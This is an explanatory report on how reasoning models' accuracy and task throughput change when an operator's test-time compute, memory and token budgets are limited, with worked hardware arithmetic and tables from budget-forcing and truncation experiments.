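# How much capability a reasoning model keeps when test-time compute is limited

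## What test-time compute is and why an operator may be short of it

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation used to run a trained AI model on a task. It is separate from the computation the developer uses to train the model beforehand, and it is needed again each time the model runs. For about a decade, AI advanced mainly through larger training runs. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, researchers have made more of their gains by letting models work for longer on each problem. Reasoning models, which are built for this, write out long stretches of working before they answer. An operator (whoever runs the model, whether its developer, a licensed user or a thief) can therefore get more out of the same model with more hardware.

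### Weights, tokens and accelerators

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each node of a neural network acts on the nodes in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does its job well. After that, the operator normally leaves them unchanged and uses the same weights to answer every question.

Someone who copies the weights therefore gets what the training produced. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, listed only two other things that a holder needs. One is the architecture, or layout of the network, which an attacker might infer from the weights. The other is compute for inference, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. That price dates from before the first reasoning models, when a task seldom took many thousands of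 tokens.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. Three English words make about four tokens. The model writes one token at a time. It processes the text so far, produces the next token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each new token takes a full pass through the model, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes, as the DeepLearning.AI lecture *Inference & Memory Fundamentals* explains. An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, explains that the hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt in one parallel step but has to generate output tokens in sequence, because each depends on those before it.

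Each pass involves billions of multiplications and additions. Operators run these calculations on accelerators, chips such as the graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) that do many simple calculations at once. A pass leaves the weights unchanged and uses up only electricity and chip time. But a given set of accelerators can produce only so many tokens per second, so using more tokens on one problem leaves fewer for others.

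### How models came to write so much before answering

Reasoning models learned to write out long working through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Earlier chatbots learned this way from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result without human judgement, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the method became central to reasoning models.

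DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published an unusually full account of how this works. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a base model and gave it problems with known answers. The prompt asked for the reasoning first and the answer after it. For each problem the training program drew 16 outputs and scored each one. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of test cases; a smaller formality, keeping reasoning and answer in their proper places, also earned reward. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The program then compared each output's reward *r* with those of its group:

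A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are right, then A is about +1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

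During this training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The outputs also grew steadily longer and came to include checks and fresh starts, and at one point in the training the word "wait" suddenly became common. The developers did not reward length, but longer working made right answers more likely, and right answers were rewarded. An earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the developers capped outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of the training and then doubled the cap, at which point accuracy and length both jumped.

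Not all of this writing is useful. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes how rewarding only the final answer pushes many models to try branches, revise steps and correct themselves as they write, and Guo and colleagues concede that their model still overthinks simple questions. This is mildly good news for an operator with little hardware, since a model may be using more tokens than it needs.

### The o1 launch

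OpenAI had brought the idea to public attention four months before DeepSeek's first version appeared. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought. The post plotted o1's accuracy on AIME problems against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against test-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots.

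Both plots had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, an analysis by the organisers of a puzzle benchmark, accordingly read the relation as log-linear: accuracy goes up by equal amounts as compute goes up by equal multiples. Written out, with C for compute,

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

On such a line, cutting compute a thousandfold lowers accuracy by 3b percentage points from any starting point. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, for example, an operator at 80% who cuts compute by a factor of a thousand still gets 50%. That would be a mild penalty for so large a cut, but relying on it would be rash, because the o1 plot covers only one model and one examination. Accuracy also can't go below 0 or above 100%, so any such line must eventually bend, and the loss depends largely on where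 it does.

Adjustable thinking has since become common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to extra computation at the time of use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now have a reasoning-effort setting. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set reasoning effort to high or above for all six models in their main experiment.

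### Three ways to spend test-time compute

An operator can let the model think longer by allowing it more reasoning tokens (the text it generates before its answer) in one continuous attempt. Researchers call this serial compute because each token depends on the ones before it. The o1 plot shows this kind of compute.

A model can also attempt a problem several times and keep the best or most common answer, which is called parallel compute. The o1 post reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem. Taking the consensus of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The first nine points took 64 times as many answers, and the next ten took roughly another 16 times as many, along with a better way of choosing among them. More elaborate methods search by branching from partial solutions and pursuing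 the promising ones, as *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes in its review of the field.

Multiple attempts help an operator most when there is a verifier, meaning anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks its output. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming version of OpenAI's o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, chosen partly by running test cases. Choosing 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. This required no selection beforehand because the contest's own grader identified the correct submissions.

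The remaining way is to let the model take more steps as an agent. An agent works through a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, returns their results and manages its context (the text it can see at each step). In McFadyen and colleagues' software tests, for example, the harness let models run commands on a computer. It also replaced the earlier part of the context with a summary whenever the context grew past 130,000 tokens, which is called context compaction. With 500 steps, an agent can try something, see it fail and fix it, which it often can't do with 20.

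These uses can be combined. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate class for hybrids. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 100 agents working in ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks. An operator's success therefore depends on how well it divides its compute as well as how much it has.

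### Budgets, curves and horizons

A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one task. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, allowed 10 million per attempt on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Their count includes input, output and reasoning tokens. For agents, most of these are input tokens, because the model rereads its record of the task at every step. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. At that ratio, a budget of 10 million tokens leaves about 172,000 for writing. An evaluator could therefore correctly report the same run as having a budget of 10 million tokens or about 172,000, depending on whether the count includes input.

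A capability curve plots success rate against token budget for a given model, set of tasks and harness. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots these curves for several kinds of work. Around 8% of the tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite went unsolved until models had a budget of 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped at a smaller budget would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. AISI points out that if a curve is still rising where the test ends, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

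A model's time horizon is the length of task it can manage, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series by the AI testing group METR, gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time on tasks of that length. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can run or how long it takes to finish a task. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

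### Two operators with the same weights

If two operators have identical model weights but one has a thousandth of the other's accelerators, the smaller operator can generate only a thousandth as many tokens in total. What it can do with the model does not have to shrink in the same proportion, because it can choose whether to accept a lower success rate per task, complete fewer tasks or work more slowly.

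Let R be the tokens per second that all of an operator's hardware writes together (its throughput), t the time available, N the number of tasks and b the tokens written per task. Then

N × b = R × t

Suppose the large operator writes a million tokens a second and the small one a thousand, each task takes a million written tokens, and reading takes no time. In a day, the large operator completes 86,400 tasks and the small one 86. The small operator succeeds on those 86 as often as the large one would, because both use the same weights and the same number of tokens per task. If the small operator attempts all 86,400 tasks in a day, it has only 1,000 tokens for each, and its success rate drops, perhaps to zero on hard tasks. It can also give all 86,400 tasks the full million tokens each, but that takes 1,000 days.

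The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or, "somewhat equivalently", the system is 100 times slower. The two are equivalent for the total work done in a day, but not for the time it takes to get one answer. A model generates the tokens within an attempt in sequence, and beyond a certain point extra accelerators do little to speed this up. At 100 tokens a second, a single attempt of a million tokens takes just under three hours. This waiting time for one task is its latency, and it is the same for a large operator and a small one, provided that the small one's hardware can run the model at that speed. If the task calls for a thousand attempts, the large operator has the throughput to run them side by side in the same three hours, while a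 small operator that can run only ten at a time needs eleven and a half days.

Long reasoning slows a model down even when compute is not short. When ARC Prize ran o1 on 400 puzzles, it took 70 hours, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, took 30 minutes.

Success per task can be compared across budgets using retained capability, which is a model's success rate at a limited budget divided by its success rate at a generous budget on the same tasks. A model that solves 60% of a benchmark with 10 million tokens per task and 45% with 1 million has a retained capability of 0.75. The ratio does not include the number of tasks or the waiting time, so both have to be reported with it.

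Which loss matters most depends on the operator. A thief who has copied a frontier model's weights still has to find the accelerators to run them, and whether this makes the theft much less valuable is disputed. Ord thinks it does for a thief who wants to serve the model at scale, but not for one who wants high performance on a few dangerous tasks. A laboratory under export controls may have excellent weights of its own, but it cannot freely buy the best chips, and it needs the ones it has for both serving customers and training new models. The number of tasks it can run is therefore likely to be its first constraint. A small institution, such as a university department or a hospital, may have an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such models particularly benefit actors with fewer resources,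 and adds that developers cannot recall them after release. A department with a single server may be content to leave a hard problem running over the weekend, but a hospital that wants an answer during a consultation has to settle for whatever the model can do in a few minutes.

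## Turning a number of accelerators into a token budget

To use the equation N × b = R × t, an analyst needs a value for R, the throughput. An analyst who knows only what hardware an operator has must estimate R from three properties of the chips: how much memory they have, how fast they calculate, and how fast they can move data out of memory. The amount of memory limits how many tasks can run at once, and the slower of calculation and data movement limits how fast those tasks run.

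Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a convenient example. It is a mixture of experts, a network made up of many smaller ones, only a few of which work on each token. As a result, it uses only 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters (weights) for any one token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the arithmetic for this model on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs.

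### Memory

Epoch AI assumes that the operator stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB). The rack's GPUs have 13,400 GB of fast, high-bandwidth memory in total, or about 186 GB each, so holding the weights takes at least three GPUs. An operator with only two would have to load some of the weights from slower memory.

The memory left over holds the key-value cache, or KV cache. As the model processes a text, it stores a set of numbers for each token, which it consults when it writes later ones. Without this store it would have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache grows with the text, and each running task needs its own. For Kimi K2.6, a context of 8,000 tokens takes 280 megabytes, or about 35 kilobytes per token. The number of tasks that fit is then

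tasks at once = (total memory − weights) / (cache per token × context length)

Four GPUs have 244 GB of memory left after the weights, enough for about 54 tasks with 128,000 tokens of context each. Eight GPUs have 989 GB left, enough for about 220 such tasks. Doubling the number of GPUs roughly quadruples the number of tasks that fit because the operator stores the weights only once.

Measurements on real hardware show the same effect. For *AgentX*, a benchmark from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The fast memory of eight B200 GPUs held a cache of about 22 million tokens, while eight B300s, which have 50% more memory, held about 43 million.

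Larger models leave less room or none. Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a single B200 server. Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, so someone with the weights of such a model might need several linked servers just to load it.

### Computation and bandwidth

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For Kimi K2.6, that is 64 billion operations per token. The model also relates each token to the ones before it, a step called attention, which takes more operations as the context grows.

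Dividing the rack's rated peak of 720 quadrillion operations per second by 64 billion operations per token gives about 11 million tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates 400,000 output tokens per second for realistic requests, so the figure based on peak speed is about 28 times too high.

Part of the difference is that the chips also have to process the input. Most of the rest comes from how a model generates text. The chips must read the weights from memory for each new token. At the rack's rated bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, reading 500 GB takes 0.87 milliseconds. The calculation for a single token takes far less time, so the circuits are mostly idle. *Memory bandwidth* therefore usually limits generation. According to *RPU* (2026), which presents a chip design specialised for reasoning models, the long outputs of these models make the problem worse.

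The remedy is to run many tasks together in a batch. The chips read the weights once per step and use them to write one token for every task in the batch. Only the KV caches need separate reading, and for a context of about 8,000 tokens that adds just 0.0005 milliseconds per task. While the chips wait for data, they can also use their idle circuits to process the input of the next batch. On Epoch AI's figures, the time to write 1,000 tokens for each of B tasks is the longer of these two:

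time for moving data ≈ 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

time for calculating ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at a batch size of about 870. The formulas give the following speeds for one rack, before real-world losses.

| Tasks in the batch | Time to write 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, each task | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
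| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 333 | 667,000 |

Running 870 tasks at once instead of one slows each task by a third but multiplies total output by 580. Beyond that point the circuits are fully busy, and adding tasks only slows each one further. An operator who needs one answer as fast as possible wastes most of the hardware, while one with a long queue of tasks can use nearly all of it.

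Real systems fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The fit implied that chips reach about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step. That delay limits any task to about 200 steps per second, however small the batch. These losses lowered the estimate for a rack from just over 600,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The lower estimate is still partly an extrapolation, because the fastest measured run used much less hardware than a full rack.

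### Reading, rereading and writing

A model processes input tokens in parallel, so it reads its weights once for thousands of them. Epoch AI's formulas imply that, at a batch size of 870, an output token takes about twelve times as long as an input token. The ratio is much larger at smaller batch sizes because fewer tasks share each reading of the weights.

Input that the model has processed before takes even less compute if the operator has kept its cache. This matters most for agents, since nearly all of the record an agent rereads at each step is unchanged from the previous step. In one test that Quilici and colleagues report, the system took about 0.32 seconds to load the cache for 32,000 tokens from a server's ordinary memory, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it. A cache that is still in the GPU's own memory doesn't need to be loaded. The chips have to read the cache at every generation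 step, though, so a long context slows generation even when processing the input takes almost no compute.

An operator short of memory loses some of this saving. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the B300s served 384 sessions at once with 91% of the input already in fast memory. The B200s served 196 sessions with only 73% there, and had to fetch nearly 20% more from ordinary memory. Fetching is much better than recomputing whatever no longer fits in fast memory. A software change that made fetching possible for this model raised output by 82% over recomputing.

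The agents in these sessions also had long contexts. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. Hardware tests with short, fixed requests don't reproduce these long contexts, so Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has built a test that replays coding agents' work and counts how many agents a system can support at an acceptable speed.

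### Tokens and tasks per day

A rack generating 400,000 output tokens per second, with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, produces about 35 billion output tokens per day. Epoch AI also estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens therefore cuts output by a factor of 40, which would reduce a single rack to 10,000 tokens per second.

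The table applies both rates to eight GB200 GPUs, one rack of 72, and a hundred racks. The budgets in the last three columns include only output tokens.

| GPUs | Input per request | Output tokens per day | Tasks per day at 10,000 tokens | At 1 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,000 | 3.8 billion | 380,000 | 3,800 | 77 |
| 8 | 128,000 | 96 million | 9,600 | 96 | 2 |
| 72 | 8,000 | 35 billion | 3.5 million | 35,000 | 690 |
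| 72 | 128,000 | 860 million | 86,000 | 860 | 17 |
| 7,200 | 8,000 | 3.5 trillion | 350 million | 3.5 million | 69,000 |
| 7,200 | 128,000 | 86 billion | 8.6 million | 86,000 | 1,700 |

The rack's figures can be scaled down to eight GPUs because the weights and a large batch still fit. Bandwidth and computing speed both fall by a factor of nine, so the best batch is still about 870 tasks, but each task runs at a ninth of the speed, only about 85 tokens per second before real-world losses. The same scaling would not work for three GPUs, because the weights would leave too little room for the caches.

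The table gives completion rates, but a single task can take much longer than a day. Epoch AI assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. At that minimum, 10,000 output tokens take about five minutes, 1 million take eight hours, and 50 million take more than two weeks unless the work can run in parallel. The eight GPUs would reach 77 tasks per day only by working on many hundreds at once.

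Ignoring context length can therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of 40. However, the long-context rows are pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that every request is new and that the model processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. An agent with a well-kept cache avoids most of that work, but the chips must still read 16 times as much cache for each token as they would with 8,000 tokens of context, so the agent's real rate should usually lie between the two rows.

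Treating a token total that includes input as if it were all output causes an even larger error. At 128 input tokens for each output token, a budget of 50 million tokens contains fewer than 400,000 output tokens. The eight GPUs could complete about 250 such tasks per day, even at the pessimistic rate. Counting all 50 million as output tokens would give an estimate of only two tasks per day.

### Checking the estimate against prices

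Market prices are an independent check. If a provider is not selling at a loss, the price of its tokens covers the accelerator time they took, so the price sets an upper limit on that time.

In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, plus a separate charge for input. Epoch AI calculated that $300 would buy about 25 million output tokens from an agent that reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, with 80% of the input at the cheaper cached rate. That is about $12 per million output tokens, including $8 for input.

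On Epoch AI's throughput figures, a rack produces about 120,000 output tokens per second at this ratio. A million output tokens therefore take the whole rack about eight seconds, or ten minutes of GPU time. If a GPU rents for $4 per hour, a round number chosen for illustration, the $12 would pay for three hours, 18 times the calculated ten minutes.

The estimate therefore passes the check, but the gap is wide. For eight GPUs at this context length, the calculation gives about 1.2 billion output tokens per day, while the price implies about 64 million. Profit probably doesn't explain the difference, since Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells this model close to cost. Providers also pay for staff and for chips that sit idle when demand is low, and they may use older hardware or smaller batches than the calculation assumes. An operator with limited compute could face some of the same losses.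 A careful analyst would report both token estimates and treat the higher one as what a skilled operator with a full queue might approach.

An operator's skill with software affects where it falls in that range. Quilici and colleagues describe dozens of recent fixes to the programs that serve models, many of which raised throughput by 10% or more on the same chips. One change to the scheduling of DeepSeek V4 Pro raised output by 141% but also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That delay would hardly be acceptable in a chatbot, but it wouldn't matter for agents running overnight.

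### Speed-ups that leave the output unchanged

Some techniques produce more tokens from the same chips without changing what the model writes. The most important is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Checking several tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chips read the weights only once either way.

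The check works by comparing probabilities. Let d be the probability that the draft model gave to a token and p the probability that the main model gives to it. The main model accepts the token with probability

min(1, p / d)

If d is 0.5 and p is 0.4, for example, it accepts the token 80% of the time. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) explains that the results have exactly the same distribution as if the main model had written every token. A poor draft model makes generation slower but does not lower quality. Some systems use looser checks that accept more guesses but no longer guarantee the same distribution.

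Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold for generating output at a fixed batch size, and 1.6- to 2-fold when processing the input is included. The technique helps only while bandwidth is the limit. In a very large batch, the circuits are already busy, and checking guesses that turn out wrong would take time away from other tasks. The figure of 400,000 tokens per second per rack already includes this gain, so applying it again would double-count it.

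Valluri and colleagues tested a variant for reasoning models that needs no separate draft model. Partway through its reasoning, the model starts drafting an answer in parallel, and when the reasoning is finished it keeps whatever part of the draft is still valid. This cut the total time to produce a response by up to 24.1% on coding and long writing tasks. Because the drafting is extra computation, it speeds up answers mainly when an operator has idle chips.

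### Dividing memory between weights and thinking

An operator with very little memory may have to choose between a larger model and longer thinking, because the weights and the KV cache share that memory. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in more than 1,700 combinations of settings, mainly with Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The experiments stored the weights in 4, 8 or 16 bits, varied the thinking budget from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, and took a majority vote over up to 16 answers.

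The caches of these small models can take up more memory than the weights. Qwen3-4B's weights take up 2.49 GB at 4 bits each, while its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 4.42 GB. For Qwen3-32B, 16 parallel answers of 30,000 tokens need 117 GB of cache, more than six times the size of its 4-bit weights.

The best way to divide memory between weights and thinking depended on the size of the weights. Below about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, extra memory raised accuracy more when used for weights than for longer thinking. For example, at 8 bits, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens of thinking beat the 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000. Above 4.2 GB, longer thinking was the better use of memory until accuracy stopped rising. Majority voting was a good use of memory only above that threshold.

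Weight precision mattered more for some subjects than for others. On competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, although both use about the same amount of memory. Higher precision also worked better for code. On knowledge-heavy science questions, 4 bits was generally the best choice. An operator who compresses a model to fit it onto fewer chips may therefore keep most of its knowledge but lose more of its mathematical ability.

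Frontier models are far above the 4.2 GB threshold, which suggests that an operator who can load one should use any spare memory for thinking. But the experiments stopped at 32 billion parameters, and newer designs have shrunk the cache. By the figures above, Kimi K2.6 needs about a seventh as much cache per token as Qwen3-32B, partly because Epoch AI assumes it stores the cache at lower precision. Kim and colleagues also mostly considered one problem at a time. In a large batch, all the tasks share the weights, so the caches take up most of the memory and the trade-off changes.

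### Why inference capacity has outgrown raw compute

Analysts often measure a stock of chips by its total calculating speed, which can be misleading for inference because inference also depends heavily on bandwidth and memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw compute, measured at 8-bit precision, grew 2.6-fold.

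The two figures differ because they count different things. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. The index grew faster than a plain count of operations, which implies that newer chips have improved most in memory and communication. Epoch AI's May study of Kimi K2.6 also found that total memory bandwidth grew faster than computation, at 4.1-fold per year compared with 3.4-fold. Nvidia's own figures suggest that more memory per chip is not the main cause. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, reports that memory per GPU rose only about 3% from one Nvidia generation to the next, while agentic throughput per dollar rose by up to 30 times. The throughput figure is a vendor's best case, and Nvidia attributes it to designing chips, networks and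 software together.

An operator limited to older chips is therefore further behind than a comparison of calculating speeds would suggest. But an older chip with plenty of fast memory may be more useful for running a model than its rated speed suggests.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents the world could run also starts from memory. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, took the projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GPUs they would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each GPU can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a result of 30 to 170 million agents running today's frontier models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours per week as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

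The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 30 to 60 million on Claude Fable 5, roughly 30 to 60 times fewer. The Fable 5 figure is less certain because outsiders know little about how closed models are built. If it is about right, an operator with a frontier model's weights and a single server should expect far fewer tasks per day than the table for Kimi K2.6 shows.

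## How accuracy on single questions changes with the length of thinking

An analyst who has worked out a token budget still needs to know what success rate to expect from it. The simplest case is one attempt at one question, where only the length of the thinking changes. Most controlled measurements of this case come from small or older open-weight models, whose thinking an experimenter can stop at any token.

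### Cutting thinking short and drawing it out

Many of these experiments use budget forcing, a method that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. To shorten the thinking, software counts the reasoning tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that normally ends the model's thinking. The model then has to answer from what it has worked out so far. To lengthen the thinking, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait" when the model generates it, and the model continues, often rechecking its work.

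Muennighoff and colleagues tried this on s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Extending its thinking raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. Budget forcing made less difference on two larger tests, raising accuracy from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The gains flattened after about six extensions. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a later thesis by one of the same researchers, Yang (2026) concludes that shortening a model's thinking has predictable effects, while extending it runs into limits. An operator with little compute mostly needs to shorten it.

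### A curve from 500 to 16,000 tokens

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to measure the accuracy of s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. The budgets covered only reasoning tokens, not the question or the final answer. If a model tried to stop early, the software added "Wait" so that it would use its full budget. The AIME problems were the 60 from 2024 and 2025.

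| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B on AIME | s1-32B on AIME | R1-32B on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 52.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | – | – | 55.6% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

On a log-linear curve like the one OpenAI drew for o1, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. R1-32B's accuracy on AIME roughly followed this pattern only up to around 8,000 tokens. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points and going from 4,000 to 8,000 added 7.3, but going from 8,000 to 16,000 added only 1.1.

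The best budget for AIME is 12,000 tokens, and a quarter of that is 3,000, which is halfway between two rows of the table. Averaging R1-32B's accuracy in those rows, 37.8% and 46.5%, gives about 42.2%. Dividing that by the 55.8% the model reaches at the best budget gives a retained capability of 0.76. The other values below are interpolated the same way.

| Share of the best budget | R1-32B on AIME | s1-32B on AIME | R1-32B on GPQA Diamond |
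|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| A quarter | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| A tenth | 0.59 | 0.60 | – |

The GPQA ratios overstate how much capability the model keeps, because the questions have four options and guessing alone scores about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies before dividing lowers the ratio to 0.83 at half the best budget and 0.59 at a quarter.

Easy and hard questions also differ greatly within these averages. MATH-500 grades its problems from Level 1 to Level 5, and Zhou and colleagues found that the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for Level 1 and 7,500 for Level 5. Suppose an operator gives every problem the same budget and cuts it from 7,500 tokens to a half, a quarter and a tenth of that, or 3,750, 1,875 and 750 tokens. Level 1 problems still have more than enough tokens at the first two budgets, so their retained capability should stay close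 to 1, and only the third budget is slightly too small for them. If Level 5 problems behave roughly like AIME problems, their retained capability is about 0.90, 0.76 and 0.59 at the three budgets. An evaluator who measures the effect of a cut on an easy benchmark will therefore underestimate its effect on hard problems.

The decimals call for some caution. With one answer to each of 60 problems, every problem is worth 1.7 points, so a single run can't produce scores such as 28.2% or 55.8%. The drop on AIME between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens is smaller than one problem's worth, and the drop on GPQA after the peak is about five questions out of 198. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the steep rise and the flattening than for the fall at the end.

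### Running out of tokens before the answer

Budget forcing always makes the model answer. An ordinary output cap stops the model, often in the middle of its reasoning, and a response without an answer normally scores zero. At small budgets, these missing answers can lower accuracy more than the shorter thinking does.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the effect on Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which can answer with or without thinking first. They gave both modes the same cap on total output. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% with thinking and 93.1% without it at a cap of 512 tokens. Truncation explains nearly all of the gap. If F is the share of responses that finish within the cap, c the accuracy of those that finish and u the accuracy of those that don't, then

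accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × u

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The rest scored 31.8%, and only because the scoring program searched the unfinished text for a likely answer, such as the last number in it. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which matches the measured score. Thinking becomes more accurate than answering directly once F, the share of responses that finish, is high enough.

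Larger models did worse under the same cap because they wrote more. With thinking on, the 27-billion-parameter model finished 0.7% of its responses within 512 tokens and scored 18.4%, compared with 95.5% without thinking. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 97% of its responses with thinking have to finish for thinking to be the better choice. Even at 4,096 tokens, it scored 87.5% on these easy problems with thinking and 98.0% without.

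Thinking helps more on harder problems, but it also takes more tokens. On MATH-500, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored higher without thinking (68.4%) than with it (54.8%). At 4,096 tokens, it scored higher with thinking (71.0%) than without (68.6%), but thinking used an average of 2,567 tokens per problem, compared with 684 for direct answers. An operator with a tight token limit might reasonably decide that a gain of 2.4 points doesn't justify using nearly four times as many tokens.

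Much of the accuracy lost to truncation is avoidable. Nie and colleagues set separate budgets for reasoning and answering. The model first tried to answer directly. If that attempt exceeded its limit, the model reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens, and a separate pass then wrote an answer from the reasoning, even if it was unfinished. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 74.0%, and a version with a larger answer budget reached 78.8%.

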